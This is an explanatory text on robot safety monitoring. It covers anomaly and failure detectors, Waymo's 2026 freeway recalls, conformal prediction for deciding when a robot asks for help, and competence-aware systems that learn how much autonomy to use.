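Recognising that traffic lights on a truck don't control traffic takes some general knowledge. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi, Rohan Sinha and colleagues tried to get this knowledge from a large language model. They used an object detector to turn each camera image into a short text description, then used the language model to check whether anything described could lead the robot to make a mistake.

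The researchers tested this in simulated driving, with scenes that included stop signs pictured on billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights. They also tested it on a robot arm that used a learned policy (its rule for choosing actions) to move objects. The model's judgements broadly agreed with human reasoning, but they depended on how the scene was described. If the object detector lists "traffic light, truck" without indicating that the truck is carrying the light, the scene seems normal.

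The alarms are also hard to trust because real anomalies are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and the model catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of normal scenes. Over 10,000 scenes it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so a car that stopped at every alarm would almost always stop needlessly. The language models of 2026 are much stronger than those of 2023 and should make fewer such mistakes, but when anomalies are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate matters.

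Speed is the other problem, because a language model can take seconds to reason about a scene. In 2024 Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues split the work between a fast detector and a slow reasoner. The fast detector uses a language model only to convert the scene description into a list of numbers, then compares that list with those from the robot's normal experience. If none are similar, it alerts a larger language model, which works out whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. The fast detector was better at spotting anomalies than GPT models that reasoned in words, even when it used a fairly small language model. One likely reason is that it had examples of what was normal for that robot, which a general model lacks.

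The robot must stay safe while the slow model works. As soon as the fast detector raises an alarm, the motion planner accepts only movements that keep every fallback possible until the slow model's answer is due. For a car whose only fallback is to stop, the condition is

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ D,

where v is the speed, T the longest time the answer can take, a the braking rate and D the distance to the possible hazard. The first term is the distance covered while waiting and the second is the stopping distance.

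At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If the hazard is 100 metres away, the car can wait for an answer at full speed for up to 2.5 seconds. If the answer may take 3 seconds, the car has to slow down at once. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared for those 3 seconds would bring it to 14 metres per second after 51 metres, and braking at 4 metres per second squared would then stop it in another 25. If turning into a lay-by 45 metres ahead were another fallback, the car would have to brake harder from the start, or it would pass the entrance before the answer arrived.

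The researchers tested the system on quadrotor drones and driving scenes. Its safety guarantee holds only if the fast detector flags the anomaly, the answer arrives within the allowed time, and at least one fallback is safe. Engineers choose the fallbacks in advance, but on a freeway neither stopping in the lane nor moving to the shoulder is always safe.

### Noticing that a learned policy is failing

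A robot arm that learns by imitating people can drift away from what it was taught. A small error puts the gripper in a slightly unusual position, where its next action is a little less accurate, and the errors build up. A monitor for this drift has to follow the whole run.

FAIL-Detect, a detector built by Chen Xu and colleagues in 2025, learns only from successful runs. At each step it scores how unusual the policy's observations are, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds the limit for that stage of the task. The limit varies because some moments, such as the first contact with an object, are less predictable even in successful runs.

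SAFE, by Qiao Gu and colleagues, monitors large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. These policies can attempt many tasks, so training a new detector for each one would be impractical. SAFE predicts failure from the policy's internal features. It learns from both successful and failed runs, and Gu and colleagues tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

Ralf Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, engineers train one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar data. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar data, so a large error suggests that the observations are unfamiliar. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples several sequences of actions from the policy and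 measures how much they vary.

| Detector | Needs failed runs for training? | What it monitors | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | How unusual each step is | Simulated and real robot arms |
| SAFE | Yes | The policy's internal features | Unseen tasks, simulated and real, with three large policies |
| FIPER | No | Unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions | Five simulated and real environments |

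All three teams report better results than earlier detectors on their own tests, with FAIL-Detect and FIPER also giving earlier warnings. The teams used different robots, tasks and policies, so the results don't show which detector is best.

Requiring two signs means FIPER raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures than if either sign were enough. Suppose each sign appears independently in 90% of failures and 10% of successful runs. An alarm that needs both signs would catch 81% of failures and go off falsely in 1% of successful runs, compared with 99% and 19% for an alarm that needs only one. In practice the two signs often appear together, so the difference would be smaller.

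A policy can also fail while acting consistently and with high confidence, for example by carrying an empty gripper to the shelf after missing the cup. Christopher Agia, Sinha and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a system called Sentinel. One part checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, and a slower part uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

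The detection rate means little without the warning time. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a detector that raised an alarm whenever a task overran would catch many failures, but usually too late to prevent them. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the ten seconds before a cup falls. A threshold of 0.8 gives two seconds of warning and a threshold of 0.3 gives seven, but many successful runs may briefly pass 0.3. Each of the three 2025 detectors sets its threshold with conformal prediction.

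### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Driverless taxis have met several such situations on public roads. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones the next spring. In April, six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

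Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided on a recall in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is a sensible precaution because it doesn't require them to be sure. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance, so it relied less on each car recognising them. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

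The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Tiền Phong's Vietnamese account of the recall documents, says that on 6 November Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, so the last three incidents happened despite that change.

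Also on 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were slowing all the traffic behind them on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared from the road, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break or rolling road block. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitates before officers close it. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. It then stayed behind the patrol cars with the other traffic.

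On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. He cited the traffic break and a case in which three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Some news reports date the Burlingame case to 5 November, but it may be the three incidents the recall documents list for 9 November.

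Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* quotes the company as saying it did this "to evaluate our performance". On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways as a temporary fix while it worked on a permanent one.

The other recall, which followed a collision in May, concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway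 lanes, manual traffic control*.

### What the cars recognised

Waymo's own documents describe several different faults, not simply a failure to understand these scenes. A separate recall in May concerned flooded roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on faster roads might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

| Incident | Did the car recognise the situation? | Evidence |
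|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | No, it did not recognise the closure signs | Waymo's recall report |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, 18 May | Unclear: it failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to other hazards, or both | Waymo's recall report |
| Flooded lanes | Yes, but it might not stop | Waymo's recall report |
| Officer directing traffic, May | Yes, but it did not keep to the instruction once the officer was hidden | Press account of Waymo's filing |
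| Closed lanes, October and November | Probably not in at least some cases | Press account of Waymo's filing |
| Traffic break, 6 November | Unknown | Video and the Highway Patrol's account |

A better novelty detector might have helped in Phoenix, although closure signs are common. It would not have fixed the response to floods, because the car had already detected the water. With the officer, the problem was memory, because only the earlier images showed that the car had to wait. The last image before it moved showed an ordinary open junction. A detector that examined each image separately would probably have found nothing wrong, just as it would with the slipping cup.

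The traffic break looks like a case of familiar objects in an unusual role. Patrol cars and slow traffic are common on freeways, but here they meant that nobody should pass. A language model given a good description of the scene might have recognised this. This reading is an inference, because the car's hesitation fits two explanations. The car may have taken the patrol cars for ordinary slow vehicles, or it may have recognised them as police and wrongly judged that it could use the gap. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* notes that the Highway Patrol had not spoken to Waymo about the incident, so the officers could describe only what the car did.

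Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argues more broadly in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements about it, but often can't understand context. His explanation fits the traffic break better than the Phoenix case, where the cars failed to recognise the signs.

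### Waymo's safety record

Riggs also says that data show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites Waymo's own figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane incidents and called them "largely isolated".

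These figures matter because a car that sometimes misjudges a road closure may still be much safer overall than the average driver. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the car handles a rare situation, as the 75 bland metres showed for Perseverance's visual odometry. Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each were an independent trial, the results would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident. Road workers, who did not choose to ride in the car, would be most at risk.

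The repeated fixes are a further reason for caution, because an update can correct the cases that engineers have studied and still leave similar ones unsolved. The closed-lane incidents of October and November came after the software update in June. NHTSA is also investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

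Making the cars stop more readily would also cause problems. During a power outage in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The number of incidents alone isn't enough evidence. If Waymo's cars passed 100 lane closures during those weeks, 11 errors would be an alarming rate, but if they passed 100,000, the rate would be about 1 in 9,000. A fair assessment would also compare that rate with how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

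## Setting the threshold for asking for help

Engineers could use the cost-based rule described earlier to decide whether a robot should act or ask for help if a confidence of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of success, but a language model's confidence scores are often far too high. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using scores from past cases to choose a cut-off. The failure detectors in the previous section set their alarms this way, and a robot can use the same method to decide when to ask a person.

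### How conformal prediction works

Engineers first collect a calibration set, which consists of N past cases in which they know the correct option. They give each case an error score:

error score = 1 − the robot's confidence in the correct option.

They then choose ε, the share of failures they will accept, and sort the error scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

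where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose own error score (1 minus its confidence) is no higher than the threshold. If one option survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose N = 99 and ε = 0.1. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error score. If that score is 0.8, an option survives when its confidence is at least 0.2. A robot clearing up an office kitchen might then handle two instructions as follows:

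| Option | Confidence for "throw away the bottle" | Confidence for "throw away the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Landfill | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Compost | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Surviving options | Recycling | Landfill and compost |
| What the robot does | Acts | Asks "landfill or compost?" |

The cut-off of 0.2 applies to every option, not just the favourite. The robot asks about the cup because compost also passes. If the engineers accept a failure rate of only 5%, they must use the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the cut-off falls to 0.08. Landfill then also passes for the bottle, so the robot asks about both objects.

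The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the correct option survives. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, but more wrong options then survive too, so the robot asks for help more often.

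A smaller ε requires a larger calibration set, with at least 9 cases for ε = 0.1 and at least 99 for ε = 0.01. With fewer cases, the rank is higher than N, and the robot has to keep every option.

### The first tests with language-model planners

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as that option's confidence score. KnowNo scores letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

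In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". The target was 85% success for each of three kinds of ambiguity, with 200 trials per kind. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target than any of the methods it was compared with.

The team also tested two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model had been told, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The main comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. The team adjusted that level so that both methods chose correct plans equally often, then compared how often each asked for help.

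| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set, but in food sorting it still asked at least once in 92% of the 50 trials. Many of these questions were necessary because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

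The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so dropping a bottle doesn't count as an error.

When the team replaced Google's PaLM-2L model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the answers labelled D and E, the system still met its planning target in the kitchen tasks, but its help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Both models are now old, and a stronger one should reach the same target with fewer questions.

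Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. A large set matters because any one calibration set may be unusually easy or hard. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the true success rate for a given set will usually lie between about 85% and 94%. The researchers therefore made their threshold slightly stricter, to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they had. For a target of 85% and 400 cases, this means calibrating as if the target were about 89%.

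### Tasks with several steps

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for the whole task. If a robot has a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. The steps also affect one another. For example, putting an apple in the wrong bin changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo deals with both problems by treating a complete run as one calibration case. Suppose the robot's confidence in the correct option was 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 over three steps. The run's error score is one minus the lowest of these, or 0.6. If the resulting threshold gives a confidence cut-off of 0.2, the robot uses that cut-off at every step. In at least 90% of new runs, the correct option meets the cut-off at every step.

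Longer tasks are more likely to include a step with very low confidence, so they tend to lower the cut-off and increase the number of questions the robot asks.

### Reducing needless questions

A robot can reach any success target by asking constantly, so the help rate needs as much attention as the success rate. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) measured how often a robot asked about instructions that were already clear. They also gave the language model worked examples from 400 tasks. For each task, people marked the valid options and the model explained why they were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt.

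The researchers tested two versions with GPT-4 Turbo. One used a conformal threshold and the other simply had the model list the valid options. These are the results on household tasks that included safety hazards, with a target of 85%:

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
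| Asked, among clear instructions | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Overconfident or wrong, among cases where it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its 85% success target, yet more than a third of the choices it made without help were overconfident or wrong, as the last row shows. The target covers all tasks together, including the many in which a person supplied the answer. The last row matters more to someone who wants to leave the robot alone, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it.

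The direct version did better on every measure of error, but it comes with no guarantee. This matters less than it might seem, because testing can show how often it keeps the correct option. If it did so in 193 of 200 representative tests, ordinary statistics suggest a true rate above about 93%. That estimate, like the conformal guarantee, requires new tasks to resemble the old ones. The direct version does lack a setting that engineers can adjust to get more success in exchange for more questions, or the reverse.

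*CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce requests for help without changing that setting. It trains the language model itself to leave fewer options in the set, and reports lower help rates than earlier methods.

### When the robot understands but cannot do it

Asking which hole a block should go in is useless if the robot can't insert the block into either one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell different kinds of uncertainty apart. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an unclear instruction from uncertainty caused by a lack of skill.

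Their system samples ten possible movements from the robot's learned policy and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, then rates how well each one fits the instruction. The list also includes "none of the above". After the conformal step, the robot has three responses:

- If one movement survives, it carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks a question.
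- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control.

The model's ratings had to be improved before calibration. If the robot was told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", it might sample ten movements that all ended at the right-hand hole, and the model would then confidently choose that hole. The researchers fixed this by having the model first list what the user might mean, including the left-hand side if the user is left-handed, and rate the options under each interpretation. "None of the above" then gets some of the confidence, because none of the ten movements would suit a left-handed user.

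In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to control the calibrated robot for about 6% of its movement steps, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same system without calibration, and training on the human corrections added another 15. Each task had only 20 ambiguous trials, so each gain amounts to three trials.

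After this training, Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system again. The robot now moved differently, so the old error scores no longer described it.

### Choosing a path for a car

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies the method to driving. One language model proposes several paths, another rates them, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If they differ a lot, or none remain, the car hands control to a person.

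The paper reports that its planner had up to 70% fewer collisions than other planners in tests on recorded city driving and a simulated highway. The result is for fully autonomous settings, so it doesn't show whether handing control to a person would work.

Conformal prediction can ensure that the surviving set usually contains a safe path, but not that the car will pick it. Doula and colleagues treat sufficiently similar paths as equally safe, but on a narrow street, two paths half a metre apart may be nearly identical by most measures even though one of them clips a parked car. The safety guarantee also assumes that the human driving in the calibration data was always safe.

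### An average can hide a bad case

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the cases a robot faces. Suppose 90% of a delivery robot's trips are by day and 10% by night. If the robot keeps the correct option on 98% of day trips and 18% of night trips, the average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The robot meets its target even though it rules out the correct option on 82% of night trips.

Engineers can calibrate the threshold separately for day and night, but they need enough cases of each and must know in advance that the difference matters. Localised conformal prediction instead gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this method to cars. The method can't help much when no calibration case closely matches the current situation, which is when a robot most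 needs a good threshold.

The average also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in a microwave or fetches the wrong drink. A variant called conformal risk control limits the average harm instead of the number of errors, but engineers must first assign a number to each kind of harm.

### When conditions change

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Calibrating a robot in one office and then using it in another can break this condition. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains robots to predict when they need help, notes that conformal guarantees formally hold only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same source. Its tests therefore include a separate setting with unfamiliar objects and positions.

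A robot can also break the condition through its own behaviour. Suppose it predicts where pedestrians will walk, and the 90th smallest of 99 past prediction errors is half a metre. It therefore stays at least half a metre from each predicted position. But people walk differently around a robot that gives them more room, so the past errors may no longer be a good guide to new ones.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

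- Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrates after each change in the robot's behaviour and repeats this until the threshold settles. In simulations with two or three moving agents, success rates rose by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.
- *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the threshold more cautious to allow for the change. For example, if new behaviour could increase any error by at most 0.2 metres, a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.7.
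- *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to the robot's current plan, then recalculates the safety distance and the plan.

Adaptive conformal prediction takes a different approach and adjusts the accepted error rate during use. In the rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the new rate is

new ε = old ε + γ(target ε − m),

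where m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers ε by 0.009, which makes the robot more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

This rule works well for predicting pedestrians, because the robot soon sees where they went. It is harder to apply to a household robot that acts without asking, since people may not tell the robot when it brings the wrong drink. The rule also needs misses to learn from, so it offers little protection against an error that wrecks the robot.

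### Missing options and wrong answers

If the correct action isn't on the list, the robot can't select it at any threshold. KnowNo's option E and the "none of the above" choice in Yuan and colleagues' system are meant to catch these cases. These options help only if the model assigns them enough confidence, so the calibration set must include cases where all the other options are wrong.

The guarantee also assumes the person answers correctly. Suppose a robot with an 85% target asks for help in 67% of tasks, and people answer 5% of those questions wrong. Up to 0.67 × 5% ≈ 3.4% of tasks could fail for that reason, so the guaranteed success rate drops to about 82%. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration. One way would be to count a case as a success only if a real user also picks the correct option.

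The wording of the robot's question can affect those errors. If the robot presents only a conformal set of two options, the person can't tell whether it rated them equally likely or strongly favoured one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that it is unclear how conformal guarantees relate to what a person needs to make a decision. The robot could also show its confidence scores, but calibration was needed because those scores are unreliable.

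### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Conformal prediction accepts a steady rate of failure, so it is poorly suited to preventing disasters. A rover with a 1% chance of destroying itself on each drive has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 drives. In such cases, the total risk over the robot's life has to stay small.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem mathematically. At each step, a learning system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps. The system never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It should end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

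The paper first proves that this is impossible in general. If the possible situations fall into a great many small regions, and the right action in one gives no clue about the right action in the next, a system that rarely asks for help will have to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may add only a tiny risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided it.

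Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's way of choosing actions must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are harmless. And advice must carry over between similar situations, a condition the paper calls local generalization:

loss of safety from reusing advice ≤ L × distance between the two situations,

where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the advice lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

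The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It follows a policy's choice only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a close enough situation. Otherwise, it asks. Learning makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Together they bring the total risk beyond the mentor's towards zero as T grows.

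This rule could catch an error that a conformal threshold would miss. In a strange situation, a language model can still assign very high confidence to one option, so only that option passes the threshold and the robot acts without asking. The distance check would make the robot ask regardless of the model's confidence.

The drawback is that the robot may ask many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the paper's upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and smaller terms, a million steps would allow about 100,000 questions when n = 1 but about 720,000 when n = 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so a real robot would need a very compact description of its surroundings.

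*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also get useful work done. It gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Trial and error doesn't work here because a wrong choice can't be undone. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that a system with a mentor can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, without ever being reset to a safe state.

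Local generalization is the doubtful assumption for a rover. If the rover describes a place only by its shape and appearance, its descriptions of firm ground and of a weak crust like the one that trapped Spirit can be almost zero distance apart. The rover would then apply old advice about one to the other without asking for help.

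## Learning how much autonomy to use in each situation

Engineers set a conformal threshold before the robot starts work, and the robot then either acts or asks for help. But a person can help in more than one way. A delivery robot at a closed door could open it alone, open it while someone watches, get permission first, or leave the door to a person. The best choice may vary from door to door, and the robot's designers can't know in advance which doors will cause trouble.

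Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, proposed a planner that learns from people's reactions how much autonomy to use. They call the combination of the robot and the person who helps it a competence-aware system. The planner picks an action and a level of autonomy at the same time, so its instruction might be "open the door under supervision" instead of "open the door".

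### Three models and four levels

The planner combines three models. The domain model is a Markov decision process in which the robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy, the cost of using each one, and which levels the robot may use for each action in each state. The feedback model predicts how the person will respond, the cost to that person of helping, and which state will follow if the person takes over.

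The journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), gives examples of what might limit a car's levels of autonomy. The law might forbid it to drive itself in a school zone, snow might confuse its sensors, or a drowsy driver might be unfit to take over. Other limits are tentative, and the system can relax them as it gains experience.

The main version has four levels of autonomy and four feedback signals: approval, refusal, override and no signal. In the table, T is the probability that the robot's own attempt leads to a given next state, and τ is the same probability when a person takes over.

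| Level | What the person does | Possible signals | Probability of a given next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Carries out the action | None | τ |
| Prior approval | Says yes or no before the attempt | Approval, refusal | P(approval) × T, plus P(refusal) if the next state is the present one |
| Supervision | Watches and can take over | Override, no signal | P(no signal) × T + P(override) × τ |
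| No involvement | Nothing | None | T |

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of its own attempts to open a door, and a person always succeeds. If the person approves 60% of requests, one step at the prior-approval level gets the robot through with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and otherwise leaves it outside. If the person overrides 30% of supervised attempts, one step under supervision gets it through with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

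The journal version changes the last row to allow for overrides, because a passenger might grab the wheel of a car that nobody is required to supervise. In both versions, the planner also tracks the robot's previous level of autonomy, because someone who is already watching may be less likely to step in, and because designers can add a small penalty for switching between levels.

### A decision at one door

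The planner compares the levels by calculating the expected cost of each. Suppose that human control costs 8 and an attempt by the robot costs 1. Asking for approval costs 2, and the person says yes with probability 0.6. If the person refuses, they handle the door instead of the robot. Supervision costs 1, and the person overrides the attempt with probability 0.3, at a cost of 10. In this simplified example, every attempt that the person allows succeeds.

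Prior approval: 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.8

Supervision: 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.7

Supervision has the lowest expected cost of the three. If experience later raises the estimated chance of an override to 0.6, its expected cost is 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.4, and the robot should ask for approval instead. Supervision and asking for approval have the same expected cost when the chance of an override is about 42%.

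Acting alone would cost only 1, but the robot may not use that level at this door until somebody permits it.

The robot learns these probabilities by recording each response along with the state, the action and the level. It then trains a model to predict responses in similar situations. Before it has any data, it treats all possible responses at a level as equally likely.

### Permission before trying a new level

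A robot that always chose the level with the lowest expected cost could never discover a better one. Suppose the robot may use only human control and prior approval at the door, and has learned that asking for approval costs 5.8. It has never tried supervision, so it assumes a 50% chance of an override and an average cost of 6.5. It will keep asking, even if the true chance of an override is 30% and supervision would cost only 4.7.

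Learning systems usually avoid this trap by occasionally trying other options at random. That would be dangerous if the option were to pull into oncoming traffic without supervision, so Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which the robot must get a person's permission before it tries a new level of autonomy.

The software first picks a candidate at random from the levels the robot may already use and those next to them. In the basic formula, each candidate's chance is proportional to e^(−cost), so levels with lower costs are more likely. At the door, the estimated costs are 8 for human control, 5.8 for prior approval and 6.5 for supervision, so the software would pick them 7%, 62% and 31% of the time, respectively. It could not pick "no involvement", because that level is not next to one the robot may already use. If the software picks supervision, the robot asks for permission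 to use that level for this action in this state, and adds it to its list only if the answer is yes.

Basich and colleagues prove that a system that starts with only the autonomy levels its supervisor would allow will never use any others. This follows almost directly from the rule, and how well it protects people depends on the supervisor's judgement. Their experiments did not test that judgement, because the software simulated the permission step. It opened the highest level when the chance of an override was below 15% in a navigation task, or below 5% when passing an obstacle.

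### Simulated deliveries and a blocked lane

The 2020 experiments used two simulated settings. In one, a robot delivered packages on a campus with road crossings and doors. The doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of the colours changed from building to building, so the robot had to learn from people's responses which ones it could open. Some crossings also had worse visibility than others, but the robot's model didn't include visibility. At first, the robot could only hand control to a human or ask for approval before acting at every obstacle.

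In the other setting, a vehicle blocked a car's lane and the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass it. The car needed approval before it entered that lane. Once there, it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so it began with supervision or human control.

The researchers measured level-optimality, which is the share of states in which the system uses the cheapest level. These are averages over 10 trials:

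| Test | Feedback signals | Level-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, same delivery every time | About 275 | Nearly 100% of the states its plan could still lead to, about 90% of all states |
| Campus, random deliveries | About 375 | Nearly 100% of all states |
| Blocked lane | Fewer than 60 | Almost 90% |

When the delivery was always the same, the robot reached its best result after about 150 runs. With random deliveries it needed about 450 runs, but it learned about the whole campus, so it could have taken on a new delivery with little further help. In both cases it learned only from the help it was already using, without extra lessons.

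During the repeated delivery, the robot's use of the levels changed as follows:

| Level | Run 0 | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Prior approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| No involvement | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

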